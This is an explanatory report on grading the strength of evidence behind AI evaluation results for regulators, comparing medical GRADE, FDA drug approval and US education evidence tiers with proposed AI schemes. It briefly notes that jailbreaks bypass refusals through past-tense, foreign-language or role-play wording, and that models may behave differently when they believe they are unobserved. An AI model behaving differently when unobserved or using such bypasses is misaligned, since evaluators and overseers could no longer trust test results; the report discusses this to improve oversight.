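# Evidence tiers for AI evaluation results and their use by regulators

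## Evaluation results, the claims drawn from them and the decisions they inform

An evidence tier is a grade for how strongly the available evidence supports one stated claim. Doctors and drug regulators have long graded evidence, and researchers now propose doing the same for evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI), the tests that companies, outside organisations and governments run on AI systems. Regulators increasingly see the results of these tests. Some results only describe what happened in the test, while others might support a decision to release, restrict or withhold a system. A grade is meant to help tell them apart, based on factors such as the size of the test, whether the testers fixed their plan beforehand, whether outsiders have repeated the work, and how far the claim reaches beyond the test conditions. There is no evidence yet that grading AI evaluations improves regulators'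 decisions, so the case for it rests on argument and on the experience of other fields.

### What an evaluation is and how its result reaches a regulator

An evaluation tests an AI system and records what it does under stated conditions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine the developer's safety procedures rather than the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, and red-teaming is an exercise in which testers try to provoke harmful output. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, found that the word "evaluation" was used for anything from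 a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk. *Position* (2025), a paper on generative AI systems, defines evaluating as making and justifying claims about a system. It helps to keep the test and the claim separate when grading evidence, because the tier depends on how well the test supports the claim.

DualChem, a recent benchmark, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the US government's testing institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best scored about 67%. To judge risk from those percentages, someone must first decide what accuracy would give a novice meaningful help in making something dangerous.

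Developers run most of the tests that accompany a new model. Outside evaluators add specialist knowledge and a different perspective. They include the nonprofits METR, which tests what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Government institutes also test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year in funding, about an eighth of the British institute's, that it has no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research.

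Results from these testers can reach a regulator in several ways. The most visible is the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, often with little detail on how the testers reached their results. An outside evaluator may also publish its own audit or test report. SecureBio did so for OpenAI's Astra model and disclosed that it had received four business days for the work, which scores alone would not show. AEF-1, the disclosure standard SecureBio follows, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

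Developers also send information directly to governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. It also reports on an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on providers' own declarations. The United States has a voluntary framework that covers only hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled it. Government agencies measure a model against a classified benchmark, and if it passes a threshold, they ask the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the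 director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors.

Regulatory reliance means a regulator's use of an evaluation result as grounds for a decision. An official who allows a release because of a figure in a system card has relied on that result, whereas one who only files the card has not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, holds that regulators have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. If so, much of that oversight depends on what such results can support.

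### Three claims from one result

AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 prompts written to provoke harmful output. Suppose a developer runs all of them on a new model and the scorers find nothing harmful. The developer, or a reader of its system card, might then assert any of the following:

1. The model gave no harmful output to the 520 prompts in this test.
2. The model produces harmful output only rarely, at a rate below some small figure.
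3. The model is safe enough to release.

The first is the most secure, but it still depends on the testers' choices. As Kaur stresses, a harm rate depends on the model, but also on elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do), the rule for scoring an answer as harmful, the kind of misuse the testers have in mind and how they sample answers. A worse model could get the same clean result from a laxer scorer. It also matters whether testers count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported four failures among 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 answers, but the card does not say how many of those were harmful. The count of prompts was accurate, but a user who receives answers would want to know the number of harmful answers. Better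 reporting can fix such problems, because the testers have the facts in their records.

The second claim requires reasoning beyond those records, about prompts that nobody tried. According to Kaur, the sample must be large enough for the rate in question, and the prompts must be roughly independent draws, since twenty paraphrases of one request provide less information than twenty different requests. If the "rate" is to mean the rate among real users, the test prompts must also represent what users will send. Harmful behaviour could be concentrated in a type of request that users make often but the benchmark hardly covers, in which case a test that found no harm would set no upper bound on the rate of harm in use.

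Inferring the third claim requires assumptions of a different kind. The developer must assume that the refusals reflect a stable disposition and not a reaction to familiar wording. Published attacks have bypassed models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in a role-play. The developer must also assume that the model behaves the same way outside tests, which evaluators increasingly doubt. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Finally, the developer must assume that AdvBench covers the harms that matter for this release, although a model that is harmless in conversation could still do harm if it has access to a company's servers.

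Even if all this held, somebody would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Kaur expresses this judgement as a ratio between the harm of releasing an unsafe model and the harm of delaying a safe one. Evaluators cannot determine that ratio by testing more prompts. Two regulators who agree on every fact about the model could reasonably decide differently because one is more worried than the other about a false clearance, a result that passes a system whose true risk is above the acceptable level.

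A clean result still has value, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to denying this. 520 clean answers can be substantial evidence about harms that an unsafe model would show often, but they provide very little evidence about rare and catastrophic harms. The same sentence in a system card can therefore deserve different treatment depending on the harm it is about.

### Descriptive claims, decision claims and the evidential inversion

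The first claim in the list is descriptive, a statement of what the testers observed. The third is a decision claim, which somebody offers as grounds for action. The second is harder to classify because it is an inference about the world but not yet a recommendation.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for sorting such cases in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper arguing for a policy at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They call decision claims "normative". Under their rule, a claim is normative if the paper making it argues, in its abstract, conclusion or policy implications, for a deployment decision, that a threshold has been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. Numbers that are not used to support such a conclusion count as purely descriptive.

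The rule classifies claims by their use, not their grammar. The paper's examples of safety claims include "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" (another red-teaming benchmark), which is worded as a test score. It becomes normative when a release decision relies on it. The second AdvBench claim can be descriptive or normative, since "harmful output is probably rare" describes an estimate, while "harmful output is below our danger threshold" is normative.

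A conference reviewer can apply this test to the text without guessing at motives, but it transfers less easily to a regulator. A developer could file only numbers and leave the reader to draw the obvious conclusion. A regulator who relies on those numbers is then the one making the decision claim and has to support it. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly foresee this difficulty, since their wider definition of a safety claim depends on how others are likely to use the claim, whatever its authors intended.

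Their main complaint is what they call the "evidential inversion". They argue that in most of machine learning, the more important an empirical claim is, the more its authors are expected to release enough for others to rerun the work. They find the reverse for claims about the safety of the most capable models. The table gives their ratings.

| Claim | Consequence | What outsiders can reproduce |
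|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning result (ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark) | Low to moderate | Most of it: code, model weights and a fixed test set |
| Capability benchmark (MMLU, a broad knowledge test) | Moderate | Some of it: the prompts are often public |
| Safety evaluation (pass rate on HarmBench) | High | Little: only a summary figure |
| Red-team summary (help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) | Very high | Very little: prose without a protocol |
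| Conclusion on systemic risk in a model card | Shapes governance | Almost nothing: no traceable method |

The paper supports the pattern with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored 40 out of 100 on average and no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test data. It also cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute tested the model independently, but key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. The paper points out that this happened under the most cooperative disclosure regime to be found.

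This is suggestive, but well short of a measurement. The ratings are the authors' own, and the index scores companies on disclosure, not individual claims on reproducibility. The paper does not sample safety claims and check how many an outsider could rerun. The pattern may also have an innocent cause, since a protocol for testing help with a biological weapon may itself be a hazard. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that point but deny that it excuses a claim outsiders can't check. They would sort claims by whether their supporting material is public, open to confidential reviewers or closed to both, and would not let the last kind justify a release. That seems right as far as it goes, because even a good reason for secrecy leaves a regulator without the evidence needed to assess the claim.

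Other critics have reached a similar view of company reports by reading them. The 2025 blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that no accountability mechanism shows whether companies run and interpret their evaluations well, and that external evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own.

### Whether the test matches the claim

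Even if every developer made its evaluations reproducible, the results might not be valid. A second team could rerun the 520 prompts, again record no failures, and still have measured the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that applying the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sets out three questions for assessing any claim: what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and do the two match? Part of answering the first question is deciding whether the claim concerns a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which can be measured directly, or a construct, such as intelligence or safety, which cannot.

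Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so difficult that experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. Developers have cited high scores on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The guide separates three claims that someone might draw from such a score:

- The system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The authors find this mostly supported.
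- It can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions with open-ended answers.
- It has general reasoning ability that goes beyond human specialisms. The authors find this largely unsupported. A defender would have to show, among other things, that performance carries over to reasoning outside science, such as logical puzzles.

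The score is the same in all three cases, and the benchmark may be sound. The main problem with the third claim is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that the claim names. The guide lists four further kinds of validity: whether the test covers all relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established standard, whether its results carry over to other settings, and whether it accounts for the effects of its own use. Construct validity matters especially for safety because the words in a decision claim ("harmless", "controllable", "dangerous") nearly always name constructs.

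Applying the three questions to the AdvBench result shows that the claim does not match the test. The claim is that the model is safe enough to release, but the test measured only its responses to 520 prompts. A model that refused every request, including a pupil's question about homework, would have passed, as would a model too weak to understand the prompts.

Weak construct validity appears widespread. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few evaluated AI capabilities rigorously. The reviewers report in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, published in Transformer, that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. A regulator applying the guide to those benchmarks would have to stop at its second question.

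The guide has limits as a tool for regulators. It describes its scoring of GPQA as subjective and does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given decision. It also concentrates on claims of ability, where people are usually tempted to read too much into a high score. When the abilities are dangerous, the temptation is instead to read too much into a low score, which may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

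### What an evidence tier grades

An evidence tier records a judgement of how well the evidence supports a claim. Each claim gets its own tier, so a single evaluation can lead to several. By the guide's reasoning, a GPQA score would put the claim about multiple-choice questions in a high tier and the claim about general reasoning in a low one.

People easily confuse evidence tiers with risk tiers, which sort AI systems by how much harm they might do and so by how strictly the law should treat them. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a class of high-risk systems and a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is one ground for putting a model in the second class. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Article 51 of the Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. If so, a badly supported result could put a model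 in the wrong risk tier.

A safety grade, unlike an evidence tier, rates the model itself, as a crash-test rating rates a car. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that under their scheme NeurIPS would certify "only the evidentiary status of claims" in the papers it publishes, and not that a model is safe. If two unconnected teams each get a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent, the claim that it can do so deserves a high evidence tier, but the model deserves a very poor safety grade. A model that nobody has tested may be harmless, but the claim that it is harmless belongs in the lowest evidence tier.

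## How medicine, drug approval and education law grade evidence

Medicine, drug regulation and education had to decide how much evidence is enough to act on long before anyone tested a language model. Their grades or standards of evidence influence which treatments doctors recommend, which drugs companies may sell and what schools may buy with federal money. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that debates about AI governance have concentrated on benchmarks and audits and overlooked a broader tradition of evaluation that public law requires.

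### GRADE in medicine

The World Health Organization and many other bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate medical evidence. For each outcome of a treatment, such as deaths within a month, raters assess all the relevant studies together and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A drug can therefore have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes.

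The starting level depends on how the researchers designed their studies. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, usually start at low because the two groups may differ in other ways. Raters then lower the level, usually by one or two steps, for serious problems of five kinds:

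- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how the researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many patients.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ between studies for no clear reason.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect.
- **Publication bias:** signs that unfavourable results never appeared in print.

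Raters can also raise the level, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the effect appeared even though the likely biases would have hidden it.

In 2020, for example, a WHO working group pooled seven randomised trials of steroids in 1,703 critically ill Covid-19 patients. Within about a month, 222 of the 678 patients assigned to steroids had died (33%), against 425 of the other 1,025 (41%). Because the trials were randomised, the evidence started at high certainty. In most of the trials, doctors knew who was getting the drug, but this matters less for deaths than for symptoms that a doctor has to judge. Several trials had stopped early, after news of a benefit in the largest one. But their results broadly agreed, the patients were the kind WHO's steroid guideline was for, and the confidence interval for the reduction in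 the odds of death ran from 18% to 47%, so it did not include zero. WHO's guideline panel rated the evidence as moderate certainty.

The evidence was weaker for hospital patients who did not need oxygen. It came from one trial, in which 17.8% of those assigned to a steroid died, compared with 14.0% of the others. This result was too imprecise to rule out either a small benefit or a serious harm, and the panel rated the evidence low. The same drug therefore received different grades for two populations, even though one trial supplied evidence for both.

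A GRADE panel decides what to recommend in a separate step, weighing the certainty of the evidence together with the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. It then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation. WHO strongly recommended steroids for severe and critical Covid-19 and conditionally recommended against them for milder illness. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) found that about 55% of WHO's strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE's developers allow this in a few situations, such as a life-threatening illness with no better option, but these seem unlikely to account for more than half of the strong recommendations.

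In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, Mustafa and colleagues (2013) tested how far raters agree by asking 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group and from 0.31 to 0.66 among students of research methods. This is a large improvement, although all the raters had training and some belonged to the group that promotes the system. Agreement is harder to reach when reviewers can't pool the results statistically. In *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity of the evidence in systematic reviews*, Berkman and colleagues (2013) tested a system similar to GRADE and found that experienced reviewers could differ greatly on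 such evidence. AI evaluations often resemble this harder kind of evidence because they use many benchmarks and scoring methods.

Raters could also agree on a grade and be wrong. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) took estimates that later evidence had settled, gave reviewers smaller portions of that evidence to grade, and checked whether higher grades went to the estimates that held up. The grades predicted this only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Defenders of GRADE can fairly reply that a grade describes how much confidence the present evidence justifies, and that its written reasons let readers disagree with it. That supports using GRADE to explain a judgement, but it gives regulators less reason to expect that a highly graded result will last.

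Critics also commonly complain that GRADE undervalues observational studies, which established that smoking causes lung cancer. Its developers point out that raters can raise the level for effects as large as smoking's. They now also let raters who assess bias with a sufficiently detailed tool start observational studies at high.

### GRADE's criteria applied to AI research

The choice of starting level also caused difficulty when researchers applied GRADE's criteria to AI studies. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of model routing, which means choosing which part of a model, whole model or software agent will handle each input, often to save computing power. They adapted GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty and rated eight findings. Only one reached moderate certainty, the descriptive finding that most routers select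 one or a few options outright instead of blending many. Every claim that one approach does better than another was rated low or very low.

The reviewers had good reasons. Most of the studies compared a new method with baselines that its own developers had chosen. Of the 2,184 studies with an empirical comparison, 38% had a high risk of bias, and only 25% reported repeated runs or another measure of random variation. Among those built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the test questions had appeared in the training data.

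One of the weakest findings was a trade-off between quality and savings in computing. Across 20 families of methods, claims of computing savings were less common where claims of better quality were more common (correlation −0.54). When Mai and colleagues kept only studies from named journals and conferences, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which chance could easily explain. They rated the finding very low.

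Their ratings follow two different rules. In the methods section, comparative claims start at low because the studies are observational and use self-selected baselines. According to the caption of the ratings table, every finding starts at high. One comparative claim in that table, about methods that route individual pieces of text inside a model, is rated low because of both risk of bias and indirectness. That rating is consistent with starting at high and losing two levels, but a claim that started at low should have dropped to very low for the same reasons. A regulator who saw only the final grade could not detect the inconsistency.

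The studies are about efficiency, so these grades don't apply to safety evaluations. But the grades show that GRADE's criteria can separate descriptive claims from comparative ones in a large AI literature, and that someone has to set the starting level in advance.

### "Substantial evidence" in US drug approval

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. Evidence either meets this standard or fails it, whereas GRADE has four levels.

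A trial is adequate and well-controlled if it can separate the effect of the drug from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, lists the main features from the regulations:

- a suitable comparison group;
- a way of selecting patients and assigning them to treatments that limits bias, such as randomisation;
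- further protection against bias, such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug;
- a well-defined and reliable measure of how patients respond;
- an adequate statistical analysis.

A trial can be well designed on paper and still be unreliable. The draft describes a randomised, placebo-controlled trial in which the drug's effects commonly reveal who is taking it. If the main outcome is how far patients can walk in six minutes, that knowledge could affect the result, and the trial may not count at all. Even with substantial evidence, the FDA can approve a drug only if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

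For decades the FDA generally took the standard to require two such trials, because a second trial makes a false positive much less likely. Researchers commonly set their tests so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a single trial. The chance of it appearing to work in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) describes this as a fall from 250 to 6 in 10,000.

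Those figures apply only to drugs that don't work. The share of successes that are false also depends on how many candidates work, as FDA officials note in the draft. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates work and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones succeed, so about a fifth of the successes are false. Requiring two successful trials leaves 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one ineffective drug. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates work, one trial each gives 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so less than 3% of the successes are false.

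Prasad and Makary, who were then senior FDA officials, argue that drug development has moved towards the more favourable case, because researchers now understand a drug's biology before they run large trials. They add that even four trials may mislead if they share a flaw, such as an outdated comparison treatment or an analysis chosen after seeing the data. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on the drug. According to the draft guidance, a single trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when the biology is poorly understood.

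### Did the FDA's default move to one trial in 2026?

In 1997, Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced in their article that this would be the new default. They said the FDA could still require two trials, for instance when a drug's mechanism is unclear. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

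The draft guidance followed in June. In it, FDA staff describe two ways a company can succeed with one trial. It can support an ordinary trial with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the drug in a closely related disease. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial, which enrolls a large and representative group of patients, measures an outcome such as survival, and produces results that hold across subgroups. Evidence from earlier phases of development may then be enough to confirm the trial's findings.

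Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised draft guidance changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes one trial as the new default and suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* says the draft makes one trial a routine route without explicitly endorsing it as the default. The second reading fits the text better, since the draft ties success to the strength of the evidence and keeps a separate route with more than one trial.

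The draft is not binding, and in late August the FDA website still marked it "Not for implementation". Both officials behind the announcement had left by the end of May. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, told Congress in a letter that two of their other journal articles were not FDA policy. The letter did not address the one-trial article, though the same reasoning might apply to it. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December.

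Officials announced a new default in 2026, and the agency proposed guidance that leans towards it, but the legal standard did not change. Practice had been moving in this direction for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on a single study. Different officials have therefore taken "substantial evidence" to require quite different things. An AI regulator that adopts a similarly general standard should expect its officials to differ in the same way.

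### The FDA's framework for AI models in drug applications

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also proposed a way to judge AI models that help produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role and scope in answering that question, including whether other evidence will also be used to answer it.

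Next, the company assesses the risk based on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose while others stay under observation. If the decision relies on the model alone, the model's influence is high, and a mistake could kill someone. The company would therefore need stronger evidence than if staff checked the model's output against an independent measurement.

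The company then plans and runs its tests, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate for that context. If it isn't, the company can gather more evidence, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by also using other information. It can also narrow or change the context of use. The conclusion applies only to that model in that context, so passing in one trial doesn't certify the model for general use.

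Under this framework, the amount of evidence needed rises with the risk, whereas GRADE users consider risk only later, when they make a recommendation. Companies can therefore test a minor tool less thoroughly than one that decides who goes home, but "credible enough" means different things in different cases. As with the effectiveness guidance, even a final version would only recommend this process, without binding companies or the agency.

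### The evidence tiers in US education law

Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on American schools, in 2015. The act defines tiers of evidence for teaching programmes and other activities.

| Tier | What the programme needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment, such as a randomised trial |
| 2. Moderate | At least one such quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment |
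| 3. Promising | At least one such correlational study, with statistical controls for selection bias |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research that suggests the programme is likely to work, and continuing efforts to study its effects |

For the top three tiers, the study must also find a statistically significant benefit. A programme's tier determines which funds a school can spend on it. Section 1003 funds, which the Act sets aside to improve struggling schools, can pay only for programmes in the top three tiers. Where other parts of the Act call for "evidence-based" activities, the fourth tier generally qualifies too. For some spending on teacher training, such evidence is required only as far as the state decides it is reasonably available.

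The fourth tier keeps new ideas eligible but is easy to meet. A software company can qualify with a diagram of how its product should help pupils, some related research and a plan to study the results. The top tier has a different weakness, since one successful study is enough however many others failed. If researchers run ten independent trials of a useless programme, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or about 22%. Under the FDA's traditional rule, a useless drug needed two false successes to be approved, whereas a useless programme needs only one to reach the top tier, in as many trials as its promoters can afford.

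The Department of Education tried to close some of these gaps with guidance in 2016. For the top two tiers, it recommended large studies at more than one site, with at least 350 pupils or 50 groups of ten or more. It also advised schools to check that stronger unfavourable findings didn't override the favourable study, and that the study's participants or settings resembled their own. But the guidance was not binding, and the Act's wording did not change.

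Schools also had to find out which tier a programme belonged to. Few districts have staff with the time and training to appraise a quasi-experiment, so clearinghouses do much of the appraisal and publish ratings. Their ratings often conflict. Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook (2023), in *How Consistent Are Meanings of "Evidence-Based"?*, compared ratings of 1,359 educational programmes, of which 83% had been rated by only one clearinghouse. Where two or more had rated the same programme, they gave similar ratings only about 30% of the time. The main cause seemed to be disagreement about whether a top rating requires repeated or lasting effects. A school could therefore find a programme rated "evidence-based" on one website and not on another, although nobody had misread the studies.

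### Design choices for a grading scheme

Anyone who designs evidence tiers for AI evaluations faces choices that these systems have made differently.

| System | What receives the grade | Form of the grade | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | All studies of one outcome | Four levels, with reasons | Informs a recommendation |
| US drug approval | The evidence that a drug works for a stated use | Pass or fail | No approval without a pass |
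| FDA framework for AI models | One model in one context of use | Adequate or not | Informs reliance on the model's output |
| ESSA | A programme, often through a single study | Four levels, mostly by study design | Some federal funds require the top three |

A body of evidence is harder to manipulate than a single study, because a lucky result is weighed alongside the failures. But an AI regulator may have only one evaluation of a new model before its release, and tests of older versions are indirect evidence at best. The regulator may therefore have to grade single evaluations. If so, it should at least ask for every test the developer ran on the same question, or it will repeat ESSA's mistake.

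A single ladder of grades is easy to write into a rule and quick for an official to apply, but it doesn't show why a result was graded low. Two AI evaluations might both be graded "low", one because it used too few prompts and the other because it measured refusals when the claim was about sabotage. More prompts would strengthen only the first. GRADE's raters avoid much of this problem by recording a reason for each reduction, so readers can see what further evidence would help. An AI scheme could keep the single ladder if every grade came with its reasons.

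The hardest choice is whether the grade should bind the decision. WHO's panels can make strong recommendations on weak evidence, and often do. The FDA can't lawfully approve a drug without substantial evidence, but its officials have wide discretion over what counts as substantial. ESSA ties some funding to the tier, which gives companies a reason to aim for the cheapest study that qualifies. A binding grade makes the definition of each tier matter more. A regulator who wants one therefore needs more precise definitions than Congress wrote for schools, and a way to revise them when companies learn to meet the wording without supplying better evidence.

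## Evidence tiers proposed for AI evaluations

Since December 2025, researchers have published at least six proposals for grading or describing the evidence behind claims about AI systems. Some sort claims by how much outsiders can check, and others by how much an auditor has seen or how realistic the test was. All six appeared as preprints. The Evidence Ladder carries a notice that it is not peer-reviewed, and the other five show no sign of acceptance by a journal or conference. Only AgentStripes includes a measurement of how consistently it assigns its grades.

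### Grades based on what outsiders can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors list every safety claim in a paper and request one of three disclosure tiers for each:

- **Public:** The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules, data and exact model version, with instructions for rerunning the test. The claim can then have full ordinary empirical support.
- **Controlled:** Publication would create a real risk, so the authors show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. They publish a summary and explain what they left out. The claim can have strong but qualified support.
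- **Restricted:** Even confidential review isn't feasible, as with some live tests for help with weapons. The authors explain why and weaken the claim to fit. It may appear as context or description, but it cannot support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is ready for release.

A claim moves up a tier when more people are allowed to examine its evidence, even if the evidence is no better. A developer who published a badly designed test of 20 prompts in full could still request the public tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly address this by requiring a scope statement for each claim, which covers the model version, whether it was tested offline or in live use, which safeguards and other components were running, and what uncertainty remains. If the statement is missing or vague, the claim counts as limited in scope whatever its tier. Reviewers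 would also flag scores that lack a margin of error.

An invented paper illustrates the controlled tier. It claims that refusal training has brought a model's help with weapons below a danger threshold. The developer ran 2,400 secret prompts, and a confidential panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The AI model that scored the answers disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the tested model had no tools for acting as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised that it was in a test. An 8% error rate across all 2,400 answers would mean about 192 mistakes, which could easily matter if a few dangerous answers were enough to cross the threshold.

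The example also has a flaw that its imaginary panel overlooks. The testers had relaxed the model's refusals to find out what it could do without them, so a low result suggests that the model lacked the ability. The invented paper's title instead claims that refusal training made the model safe. Reviewers can see all the evidence and still fail to ask whether the test matches the claim.

Nobody has tried the scheme yet. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with a checklist, then piloting a panel of five to seven people that would review at most five papers per conference cycle, taking 200 to 300 hours of the panel's time. They acknowledge that few reviewers are qualified and that some have ties to the companies they would check, so panel members would have to withdraw from cases involving recent collaborators. The scheme is meant for NeurIPS, a conference that can't compel anyone to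 hand over documents. A regulator with that power might be able to examine evidence that NeurIPS can't, so a claim in the restricted tier for one might belong in the controlled tier for the other.

*Evaluation Cards* also concerns what outsiders can check, but it describes a working online tool that gives no overall grade. The tool collects published evaluation results and shows four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the published record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test.
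- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an independent party reported the result, and which risks the benchmark is relevant to.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% between test set-ups or between reporters.

The tool's makers applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained about 17% on average. These are gaps in public records, so developers may well have the missing settings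 in their own files.

For 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. That is a good reason not to rely on a single score, although the 5% threshold does not account for the fact that scores on small tests can differ by that much by chance.

*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition's guide to its own tool, lists what officials can responsibly say based on the cards. They can report what share of a model's results is fully documented, what share came from independent evaluators, or that the collection contains no safety evaluations of the model. They cannot responsibly say that a model is the safest, because the cards do not certify or rank models.

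The guide presents completeness as whether anyone evaluated the relevant risks, but the completeness score in the technical paper measures how well a benchmark is documented. A model could have excellent documentation for its mathematics benchmarks without ever being tested for biological risk. Each model's page also shows the percentage of its record that is documented (36% in the guide's example). A busy official could easily mistake this for an overall grade, which the designers chose not to give. The makers interviewed 12 people and report generally positive feedback, but they have not yet systematically studied whether readers understand the cards correctly.

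### Grades based on what an auditor has seen

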